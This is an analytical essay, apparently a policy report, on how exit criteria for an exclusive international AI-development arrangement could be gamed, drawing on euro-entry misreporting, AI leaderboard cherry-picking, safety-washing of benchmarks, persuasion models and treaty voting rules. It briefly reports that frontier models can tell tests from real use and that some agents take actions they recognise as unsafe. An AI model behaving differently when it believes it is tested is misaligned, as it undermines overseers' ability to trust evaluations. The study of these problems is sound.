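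Eurostat described much of the earlier data as incomplete, which does not show whether anyone meant to mislead. The revised figures also had weaknesses. RTÉ reported that a conservative government had ordered the audit after replacing a Socialist one. The new government therefore had a political reason to find large deficits in its predecessors' accounts. Eurostat had also wanted to count military equipment when it was delivered, but Greece could supply only payment dates.

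Greece achieved some of its success without misreporting. Noyer (2000), in *Presentation of the ECB Convergence Report 2000*, told the European Parliament that Greek inflation was 2.0%, below the limit of 2.4%, partly because the government had cut indirect taxes. He expected upward pressure on inflation as the effect of the cuts wore off. The cuts were legal and public, but they are an example of causal Goodhart because they lowered prices for a while without changing the longer-term pressures that the criterion was meant to detect.

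National governments compiled the figures, and Eurostat had no power to audit them. Eurostat had questioned Greek statistics far more often than those of any other member and had published reservations about them. These did not keep Greece out, and by the time the full revision appeared, the decision to admit it was practically irreversible. Jean-Claude Trichet, president of the European Central Bank, called the revision "an enormous problem", yet the European Commission told Greece that it would not be ejected, according to European Sources Online's *Greece given legal warning for gross under-reporting of deficit* (2004). Parties to an AI agreement would find it at least as hard to reverse a premature opening once laboratories had trained new models and copies of them had spread.

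The debt rule failed in a different way. Greek debt stood at 104.4% of GDP on the figures of the time, and forecasters expected it to fall to 103.7% a year later. At that pace, reaching the limit would have taken more than 60 years. Noyer expressed "ongoing concern" about whether this was satisfactory, but the governments accepted it. In 1998 the European Commission had recommended eleven states for membership on the ground that they met the conditions, even though two of them, Belgium and Italy, had debts about twice the limit. After that, refusing Greece because of its debt would have been awkward.

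Sweden shows how a state can avoid meeting a criterion. In 1999 it had a budget surplus, low inflation and debt of 65.5% of GDP, and the treaty committed it to adopting the euro. But it had not joined the exchange-rate mechanism, which was also a condition, and it still uses the krona. If an exit criterion for AI required the incumbent members to do something, such as build a shared testing centre, they could prolong exclusivity by not doing it.

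### Private testing in AI rankings

People already dispute whether companies game AI tests, although far less depends on the results than would under a treaty. On the website Chatbot Arena, people enter a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a ranking that companies and journalists follow closely. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models are in the ranking.

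To test whether a company gains by submitting several versions of a model and keeping only the best score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena, which runs the ranking, replied that the margins of error of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose its best score benefits from that noise.

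The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. Arena's figure is the more convincing estimate of the gain from luck, but new votes cannot correct for a version tailored to the voters. In a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the ranked version of Llama 4 to please people.

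Arena also said that every company could test privately and that it had published its policy in March 2024. Willison was disappointed that Arena had not answered the complaint about cherry-picking, since the hidden scores would have helped the public judge the companies.

In another experiment, similar to the teaching example, Singh and colleagues trained models with increasing amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. When this data made up 70% of the training mixture, the model's success rate on ArenaHard, a similar automated test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was little benefit on other tasks. This shows that training for one kind of test can produce large gains that mostly don't carry over to other tasks. It doesn't show how much a company could improve its position in the real ranking because, as Arena pointed out, ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

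Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the score of a model tested before release now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies can still test several versions and see the results privately, and Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish every score permanently.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden attempts a published lead can survive. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 27 of them gives fewer chances of a lucky score than testing 27 unrelated models. In their scenarios, the 27 versions were equivalent to 5 to 19 independent attempts.

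Private attempts could greatly affect whether a programme reaches a pass mark. A programme with a true safety score of 60 has about a 2% chance of passing a single test if the pass mark is 70 and random errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. If it can report the best of several independent tests, its chance rises to roughly 11% with 5 tests, 35% with 19 and 46% with 27. An exclusive body that wanted to keep its monopoly could instead report only its worst result.

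Yang and Chen also compared each model on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, with the next one down. In 391 of 394 cases the lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming nobody had hidden anything. People can still use such scores sensibly. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) describes interviews with eight computer science researchers, all of whom distrusted the rankings but used them as a rough guide when choosing models. A treaty that automatically opened development at a score of 70 would not allow that kind of caution.

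### Numbers or discretion

Experts or governments could instead judge the evidence as a whole. They could notice a suspicious score, consider research that no test captures and respond to dangers the drafters had not foreseen. But discretion can be abused too. The whaling moratorium had no exit condition and Intelsat's test of "significant" harm was undefined, so in both cases governments were free to reach the answer they preferred.

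The euro criteria included both a numerical limit and a judgement about whether progress was at a "satisfactory pace", and both let Greece in. The advantage of the numerical limit was that an audit could later show that Greece had missed it, and by how much, while no audit could prove that governments had misjudged the pace. Cheating on a number usually requires someone to leave out a purchase or alter a test, which may leave evidence, whereas a government can abuse its discretion just by saying that it is not yet convinced.

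A numerical pass mark also protects applicants. An excluded state that knows the mark can plan its research and complain publicly if it passes and the incumbents still refuse to open the arrangement. Without a number, nobody can show that the incumbents have broken a promise.

However, a numerical criterion does not remove discretion, because somebody still has to define what counts. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Arena began counting failures per command in its measure of how reliably models use a computer's command line, and many models changed rank. Arena explained the change publicly and promised to publish recalculated scores. Parties to an AI treaty would face similar choices about what counts as a successful jailbreak or a serious incident, and a majority could use those choices to change the result without changing the pass mark. The European Union had this problem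 because its accounting rules did not cover every transaction. Eurostat consulted a committee of national statisticians and central bankers on disputed cases and published the committee's opinion alongside its own decision.

The choice between numerical criteria and discretion therefore depends on whether the proxies or the judges are more reliable. For AI, neither is very reliable at present, because nobody has a score that closely tracks the danger of wider development, and most governments that might judge the evidence would have a stake in the answer.

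The parties could require both a passing safety score and the incumbents' approval, but the incumbents could then refuse to open the arrangement even after the excluded states had passed. If a passing score instead created a presumption in favour of opening, the incumbents would have to give reasons for staying closed. Intelsat's presumption in favour of small competitors worked this way, but it relied on telephone traffic, which is easy to count. With today's safety scores, a presumption would also help any programme that had passed by gaming the tests, so the incumbents would need enough access to the programme to detect gaming.

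## Safety-washing and overstated danger

A party can mislead the judges of an exit criterion by choosing which tests to run and which results to publish, even if it games none of the tests. Safety-washing means presenting evidence so that an AI system or method looks safer than the full evidence shows. For example, a laboratory might accurately report that testers broke its system's protections in 1% of attempts in English, but omit that they succeeded in 30% of attempts in other languages. The Goodhart effect, by contrast, can make a proxy unreliable without anyone misleading others. A laboratory might train its system to resist a standard set of jailbreaks and sincerely believe the excellent score, even though the score may no longer be a good measure of safety.

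The term "safety-washing" echoes "greenwashing", which means making a product look better for the environment than it is. Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022), a LessWrong post, is an early example of its use. A research paper of the same name by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave the term a narrower meaning: misrepresenting gains in general capability as gains in safety, "intentionally or not". Intent matters when asking whether a government is manipulating the criterion, but whoever judges whether the criterion has been met has to correct the misleading picture in either case.

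### Capability mistaken for safety

Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether benchmarks (standard tests) for AI safety measure anything besides how capable a model is. They took 26 chat models of the time and collected each one's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. From these they calculated a single capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much as possible of the variation between models. It accounted for about 71% of that variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse order. Higher scores always mean safer models in this selection of their results:

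| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
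| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, so a developer could improve its results on them just by training a larger model. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

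This would matter a great deal for an exit criterion, because an exclusive body could report better truthfulness every year while its models also learned more about biological weapons. Someone who wanted to open development would cite the first three rows of the table, someone who wanted to keep the monopoly would cite the last two, and both would be citing accurate results about the same models.

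A safety improvement that correlates highly with capability can still be real, since a more capable model may well repeat fewer falsehoods. But such an improvement gives no reason to think that safety is catching up with the dangers that grow with capability. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on problems that making models larger will not solve.

Ren and colleagues also give an example of misleading presentation. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions that can be answered from the accompanying passage and others that cannot. The test's makers included the answerable questions only for comparison, and results on them correlate 76.8% with capability, but Google DeepMind reported those results as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake and do not allege deceit. As more general explanations, they suggest that companies want to look responsible, that researchers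 want grants, and that colleagues label almost anything from a safety team as safety work. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not measure how common each one is.

A commenter on the team's own summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so the method's correlations may only reflect that trend. Someone could also make a benchmark look independent of capability by picking models with unusual safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and do not show cause and effect, but defended them as a practical first step.

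Later studies have broadened the criticism. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommended borrowing from established risk management, including better ways of expressing probabilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same quality agree. Tests of capability mostly agreed, but tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content often did not, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. Benchmarks that used an AI model to grade answers resembled one another more than benchmarks said to measure the same thing did.

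Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. Their findings held for models released before and after October 2024, so the problem persists in models newer than those Ren's team studied. They caution that weak agreement between tests may only mean that a quality such as bias has several parts. Even so, a treaty that required systems to "refuse harmful requests" would let the parties choose among tests that give different results.

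### How parties can select evidence

A model's safety ranking can depend heavily on the choice of test. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models on three benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. It came second to last at resisting malicious instructions planted by others, and last at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. Wang and colleagues regard such disagreement as natural because the benchmarks measure different things. Publishing just one of these results as the model's safety score is misleading.

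Another weakness of the AgentHarm result is that the score depends only on how much of a harmful task the agent completed, not on whether it refused, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails also looks safe. Excluded states, which could lawfully test only weaker systems, might get reassuring results simply because those systems fail at the tasks.

Choosing which models to include can matter as much as choosing the test. In their first seven models, Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a strong trade-off between two kinds of safety, with a correlation of −0.64. Across all 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative. A party that could pick its seven models would have a good chance of finding the pattern it wanted.

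Testers also decide how to set up the system. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared six models in four configurations, which differed in the software built around the model. One configuration lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. If a treaty set a pass mark but did not specify the configuration, that difference could determine whether a system passed.

Developers can then leave out unwelcome results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively in model cards, the documents in which they describe a model and its tests. The incentive alone does not show how often they do so. Outsiders could hardly find out, because developers withhold much of the information needed to check. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier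 AI Safety Claims* (2026), when developers compare a model with its base version, they almost never release the evaluation pipeline or the reward model, which scores answers during training.

A developer can also mislead by testing a safer system than the one at issue. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, criticises developers who publish results only for models with safeguards in place. Such results are little help in judging what a thief could do with the unprotected model. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell which system the developer tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that seven publish numerical safety results, but that none gives the public a way to link its results to the exact version customers are using. The exclusive body could similarly ask the world to accept its current model after publishing careful tests of only the previous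 year's.

Finally, someone can overstate a narrow result. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a British government institute reported some evidence that the models it tested would not sabotage safety research. It also listed what it had not tested, including other forms of sabotage. A diplomat could still overstate the result by telling a conference that the British government had found these models safe. Evidence that an agent recognises danger also does not show that it will avoid it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that in several benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

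*EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that frontier models can also tell tests from real use far better than chance, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it appears. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment for this reason.

More paperwork would only partly help. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way of reporting tests, warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of rigorous testing. Companies can also be selective in announcing changes to their rules. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. One developer announced that it would report on risks every three to six months but did not mention that it had dropped an earlier rule tied to growth in training computation. These examples establish that important information goes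 missing, but not that anyone meant to deceive.

### Persuading a judge with an honest test

A party that publishes every result can still influence the decision if it designs the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and must report the outcome truthfully. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By designing the investigation well, the prosecutor gets a conviction 60% of the time, even though the judge knows how the investigation was designed.

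The same numbers apply to an exit decision. Suppose that a new safety method has a 30% chance of making wider development safe, that an advocate of opening development designs the test, and that the judge will open it if at least 50% confident that the method works. The judge would refuse without a test, and would open development 30% of the time with a perfect one. The advocate does best with a lenient test that passes every safe method and three in seven unsafe ones. Out of 100 such methods, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones would pass. A method that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being safe, which is just enough for the judge, who opens development 60 times in 100 and is wrong in half of those cases.

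In general, if the initial chance of safety is *p* and the judge requires confidence *t*, the advocate can win approval with a probability of at most *p*/*t*. A stricter bar leaves the advocate much less room:

| Confidence required | Unsafe methods the test can pass | Chance of approval | Chance of approving an unsafe method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 30% |
| 75% | 14% | 40% | 10% |
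| 95% | 2.3% | 32% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 30% | 0.3% |

A strict bar does not restrain an incumbent who wants to keep development exclusive. The incumbent only needs an uninformative test, such as one that every method fails. The judge learns nothing from the result, so their estimate stays at 30% and they refuse to end the arrangement.

An incumbent could do nearly as well when the evidence of safety was already strong. Suppose years of research had made the judge 97% confident that a method was safe, with the bar at 95%. A useless test would leave that confidence above the bar and lead to opening, so the incumbent would design a harsh test that fails every unsafe method and 58% of the safe ones. A failed test would lower the judge's confidence to just under 95%, so the judge would refuse about 59% of the time, even though the method had only a 3% chance of being unsafe.

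Nobody could tune a real test this finely. The model also assumes that the judge understands how the test works, and a judge who didn't would be easier to mislead. But the model shows that a duty to report honestly is not enough if one side chooses what to investigate.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the advocate cannot alter the report. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops this assumption and considers an official body that usually reports what it finds but sometimes says whatever the interested party wants. Suppose that assessors have a perfect test, but there is a 5% chance that the advocate dictates their report. A favourable report would then raise the judge's confidence from 30% to only about 90%. A judge who required 95% would never open unless the chance of a dictated report fell below about 2.3%. When the bar is very high, incumbents could block opening by raising a small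 doubt about the assessors.

### Who pays for research and when approval should come

Real safety research is expensive, and whoever pays for it may give up before finding the answer. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for drug trials and a regulator that decides whether to approve the drug. The company profits from any approval, while the regulator gains if the approved drug is good and loses if it is bad. As results arrive, they revise their shared estimate of how likely the drug is to be good. The company can abandon the drug whenever further research no longer seems worth the cost.

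The outcome depends on how much evidence the regulator can demand. If the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request for approval, it stops its research as soon as the regulator would rather approve than refuse. If the regulator can always ask for more evidence, it sets a higher bar, because it benefits from the evidence while the company pays for it. The company then gives up sooner after bad results. Both do better if the regulator commits in advance to a lower bar than it would otherwise set, because the company then continues its research for longer.

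Henry and Ottaviani describe American drug regulation as moving roughly through these arrangements. In the early twentieth century, companies mostly decided for themselves when to start selling. After a toxic medicine killed some 106 people, a 1938 law led to the Food and Drug Administration gaining the power to ask for further evidence. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress let the agency set standards in advance.

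Excluded states that paid for safety research while incumbents judged it would be in the company's position. Suppose again that a method starts with a 30% chance of being safe and that the bar is 95%. If research cost nothing and nobody gave up, about 32% of such methods would reach the bar. If researchers gave up once confidence fell to 10%, only 24% would reach it. If they gave up at 20%, only 13% would, and they would have abandoned more than half of the methods that were in fact safe. (With small steps of evidence, the chance of rising from *p* to the bar *S* before falling to the stopping point *s* is (*p* − *s*)/(*S* − *s*).)

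These results support granting approval as soon as the evidence meets a standard that the parties set before the research began. They also support charging part of the cost of extra studies to whoever demands them, since a judge who pays nothing has little reason to stop asking. But the regulator in the model wants good drugs on the market. An incumbent that would never agree to end the exclusive arrangement could use the power to request one more study as a veto.

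Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research is costly enough, society is better off giving the applicant more authority, even though more bad drugs then reach patients. They count the company's profit as part of the benefit to society. Their conclusion is a poor guide where one wrong approval could be catastrophic for everyone, though excluded states might like it.

### When parties would disclose everything

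Under some conditions, parties can be expected to reveal all their results even if no rule requires it. For example, several programmes might each have measured how often their safeguards fail. The judge knows that the rates are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, and programmes can hide their results but cannot falsify them. If all of them stayed silent, the judge would assume a rate of 5% for each, so programmes with lower rates would publish. The judge would then assume that the silent ones averaged 7.5%, so those between 5% and 7.5% would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the programme with the worst rate has nothing to gain from publishing.

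This depends on the judge knowing that every programme has results. If only half of them have run the test, a programme with bad results can stay silent and pass for one that hasn't run it. In this example, roughly two in five of the programmes with results would stay silent, namely those with failure rates above about 5.9%. A rule that made every programme register a test before running it would prevent this, because the judge would know which ones had run the test.

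Unravelling can also fail when publishing evidence is dangerous. A detailed account of how a safeguard stopped a request for help with a biological weapon might teach someone to get around that safeguard. Incumbents could cite this risk honestly or as an excuse for not publishing.

The most serious obstacle to unravelling is the default outcome. Unravelling depends on the judge assuming the worst about whoever stays silent. For an incumbent that wants to keep its monopoly, the worst assumption would be that its hidden results are reassuring. If exclusivity continues until someone proves that opening is safe, the judge cannot end it on that suspicion alone, so the incumbent loses nothing by staying silent.

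### Making AI look more dangerous than it is

The methods a party can use to make AI look safe can also be reversed to make it look dangerous. An incumbent could test a model with its safeguards removed and present the results as if customers would use it that way. It could publicise the only failure in 200 trials, or rely on benchmarks such as WMDP, on which more capable models appear less safe. Some of this would be legitimate. For example, testing a model without safeguards shows what a thief could do with it, so whether the result misleads depends on how the incumbent describes the test.

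A badly chosen measure can encourage false alarms. On R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, models read records of what AI agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. A program that calls every record unsafe scores 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models they tested, because the scoring formula gives no direct credit for recognising safe behaviour. If a fraction *u* of the records is unsafe, this program scores 2*u*/(1 + *u*), so it would score 0.89 if 80% were unsafe. Grading an agreement's assessors this way would favour those who call everything unsafe.

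Desai and colleagues recognise that people could use their research on safety-washing as a pretext to oppose testing AI for safety at all, which is the opposite of what the researchers intend. Incumbents could likewise dismiss any good result as safety-washing without saying what evidence was missing.

Withholding reassuring results would be simpler still. Suppose the exclusive body found a cheap way to make models resist jailbreaks and kept it secret for five years. Outsiders would keep failing a test they could have passed, without anyone having lied. This is conjecture, as is most of the argument that incumbents would overstate danger. The studies of benchmarks and disclosure mostly concern companies that gain from looking safe because they want to sell their models. A monopoly would reverse that incentive for incumbents, so current practice is weak evidence of how often they would hide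 good news.

Finke warns that an incumbent could stage AI incidents if the exit criterion were an absence of them. This would be the most drastic way to overstate the danger, though he cites no case of it happening. Staging incidents would not require frontier AI, since he expects systems at least as powerful as today's to remain in use. An incumbent might only need to tolerate a criminal group that misused those systems.

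Suspicion of sabotage could do as much damage as sabotage itself. Suppose a judge is 80% confident that opening is safe, and expects a serious incident in 10% of years if it is safe and 50% if it is not. An incident would reduce the judge's confidence to 44%. If the judge also thought there was a 30% chance that someone would stage an incident in a year without a genuine one, confidence would fall only to 69%. Excluded states that wanted an early opening would therefore benefit from spreading rumours of staging, because the judge would then discount genuine warnings too.

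## Who decides, and what happens when the parties disagree

Even if every government believed the same evidence, some would want to open development at a level of risk that others thought too high. The result would then depend on how many votes it takes to change the arrangement and on the default outcome, which is what happens to the exclusivity if nobody gets enough votes. These two rules can matter more than the wording of the exit criterion.

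In the private-stakes model, an incumbent with a moderate stake favours opening when the risk of catastrophe is below 0.5%, and an excluded state when it is below 3.5%. Suppose both have a vote, the criterion is an "acceptably low" risk, and assessors estimate the risk at 1%. If exclusivity continues until both states agree to end it, the incumbent refuses and development stays closed. If exclusivity lapses unless both agree to renew it, the excluded state refuses and development opens. The default determines the outcome whenever the risk is between 0.5% and 3.5%. A more exact criterion, such as "below 2%", would narrow the dispute, but the states could still disagree about whether the estimate was right, and the outcome would again depend on the default.

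The effect is weaker when a decision needs fewer votes. Suppose that five states would open below risks of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 3.5%:

| Votes needed to change the default | Exclusivity continues by default: opens below | Exclusivity lapses by default: opens below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 of 5 | 1% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.5% | 3.5% |

Under a simple majority, the state in the middle decides the outcome, regardless of the default. Each extra vote required moves that deciding role closer to the state that most favours the default. A government can therefore safely agree to a very demanding voting rule if it chooses the default.

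The parties also need a rule for when to stop gathering evidence and vote. *Collective Sampling* (2023) uses a theoretical model of a committee that searches for public information before choosing between two options, and finds that a committee of any size can be analyzed as if it had only two pivotal members. An exit decision has a similar structure, but a majority rule would not help if any incumbent could block the exit by always requesting another study.

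States might also pay each other to agree. At a risk of 1%, opening is worth −0.5 to the incumbent and 2.5 to the excluded state, so the excluded state could pay the incumbent 1 to open and both would gain. At 3%, the values are −2.5 and 0.5, and under a lapsing default the incumbent could pay the excluded state 1 to renew. If such deals were easy, these two states would open whenever the risk was below 2%, because their private stakes cancel out, and the default would determine only who paid. But an incumbent could not undo the opening if the payments stopped, and states without nuclear weapons found that the promises they received for making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995 were hard to enforce. The default would therefore still have much of its influence over whether the states open.

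### Voting rules in four proposals

Scher and colleagues' draft for MIRI has a companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two have different voting rules, but both would restrict everyone, as would Finke's cap on computation. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closest to an exclusive arrangement. In it, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the satellite consortium. He calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

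Neither MIRI's drafts nor MacAskill's has a separate voting rule for ending the restrictions. The parties would have to use the general rules for raising the limit on training runs or for amending the treaty:

| Proposal | Who must agree to raise the limit | Who must agree to amend the treaty | If they do not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The US and China, each with a veto | The council, by consensus (at first the US and China) | The ban continues |
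| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | A majority of a 15-member council | Every party | The ban continues |
| Forethought | Apparently a simple majority of votes, which the US holds alone | Two thirds of votes | The ban probably continues |
| Finke | All parties, or a named group of them | Not specified | The agreement ends after five years |

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body can propose new training limits, but each member of the Executive Council can veto them. Other governments may recommend amendments, which the council need not adopt, and may attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule makes the treaty resilient to short-term pressure to weaken it. This is true as long as either the United States or China, which each hold a veto, resists the pressure. If both wanted to resume development, they could amend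 the treaty over the objections of every other party.

A dissatisfied state could not escape the ban by leaving. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the other parties could respond with sabotage or military force.

The companion draft gives more governments a say. Its council has five permanent members and ten elected ones, and can change the training limits by a majority of those voting. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough. An amendment fails if a single party objects. The draft requires an amendment for "fundamental revisions" but does not define them, so raising the limit a hundredfold could be treated as a technical adjustment that six governments could approve or as a fundamental revision that any one government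 could block.

The two drafts also have opposite defaults for individual medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The companion version lets a run go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days. But the agency can extend that period as often as it likes, so a developer's only protection against a long delay is to appeal.

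### American votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Members of MacAskill's consortium would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ operations outside the project without its permission. Votes would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would get 52%, the other eight founding members would get 15% between them, countries that respect the ban would get 10%, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any of them. With the support of all the other founders, it would have 67%, just enough to pass one.

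The United States might reach two thirds alone. Companies may buy some of the 23% but cannot vote. If they bought all of it, and the count left out shares without votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. The same could happen in the early years, before the project had sold those shares. As a safeguard, MacAskill's summary also requires two thirds of the founding members, or six of nine, to agree to major decisions, but his draft treaty text omits this condition.

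It is also unclear whether opening development would be a major decision. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes treaty amendments and the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but not changes to the 10²⁷ limit or permission for a particular outside project. If those are ordinary decisions, they need only a simple majority, which the United States has. It could let American companies resume frontier work and refuse everyone else, as long as inspectors verified that the new models could not do much to automate AI research. The other members could not loosen the ban without American consent, even if they all agreed.

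MacAskill defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join, and thinks the likely alternative is a project that the United States controls entirely. To compensate, he would give the other founders some physical power over the project. Their leaders would have access to kill switches in its data centres, and if the technology allowed it, nobody could decrypt the model weights without the consent of two thirds of the founders. These measures would help the other founders stop the project if the United States tried to seize it, but would not help an excluded state get permission to build its own AI.

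The treaty is meant to be temporary. Members must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner, but the draft has no rule for what happens if they fail. A missed deadline would probably leave the monopoly in place. The original Intelsat also began with an interim agreement, in 1964, which its members aimed to replace by 1970 but kept in force until its successor was ready in 1973. And under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a treaty ends either as its own terms provide or by the consent of all parties.

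Incumbents could also dispute when the five years begin. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, and would have an expert committee decide, if necessary, when AI has reached that point. A member that liked the interim arrangement could keep arguing that it hasn't, by finding tasks that people still do more cheaply. The 2045 date limits how long this could work.

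### Finke's five-year limit

Finke recommends the opposite default. A new organisation would have five years to draft the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties had not accepted its conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke expects some parties to be more worried about AI than others, so he thinks requiring their consent will prevent conditions that are too lax or too strict. If no conditions were likely to satisfy everyone, the agreement could name a smaller group whose consent would be enough.

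The default undermines half of that protection. A party can reject conditions it finds too lax, but it then needs the others to agree to an extension. A party that wants to open early can reject every condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to end. In the model, the excluded state would do this whenever the risk was below 3.5%. Finke was writing about a cap that also binds the leading states, so a government that let the agreement lapse would face renewed competition from all of them. Under an exclusive arrangement, an excluded state would have less to lose from a lapse, because it would already be far behind.

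Finke would also include an escape clause for extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up, and would omit the clause if there were no such country. He chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If the United States or China withdrew, the other would have little reason to keep restraining itself, so either could in practice end the agreement in four months, regardless of the voting rule.

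### Sanctions on Iraq and Iran

Disputes over United Nations sanctions show how much a default can matter when governments distrust one another. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and kept them in force after the war. Under Resolution 687 of April 1991, ending the ban on buying Iraqi oil and other goods depended mainly on the Council agreeing that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. The criterion was fairly clear, but it had no deadline, and any of the five permanent members could veto a finding that Iraq had met it.

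The lawyer David Caron analysed this problem in 1993 and called it the "reverse veto". A permanent member usually uses its veto to block a new measure, but here it could use the veto to stop the Council from ending an existing one. According to *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015), Caron concluded that such resolutions do not expire on their own and that the Council could lawfully adopt an easier voting rule for ending them.

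The United States came to apply a different criterion from the one in the resolution. In March 1997 its Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes from inspectors, so American officials had good reason to distrust it. But Iraq had less reason to cooperate if doing so would not end the sanctions. The Council lifted most of the sanctions in May 2003, after an American-led invasion removed the Iraqi government. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

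A default that favours the status quo can also deter governments from agreeing to a restriction. Galbraith argues that the difficulty of undoing resolutions makes Council members wary of letting them pass. After its experience with Iraq, the Council used time limits more often, such as a one-year limit on sanctions against Liberia in 2001. Excluded states deciding whether to join an AI agreement would have the same worry, so incumbents who insisted on an indefinite monopoly might get fewer signatures.

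The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 reversed the default. The Council ended its earlier sanctions on Iran, but any state taking part in the deal could complain of a serious violation. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off, and a permanent member that had complained could veto that. Galbraith puts the minimum delay at 65 days, including the deal's own dispute procedure. This "snapback" would expire after ten years.

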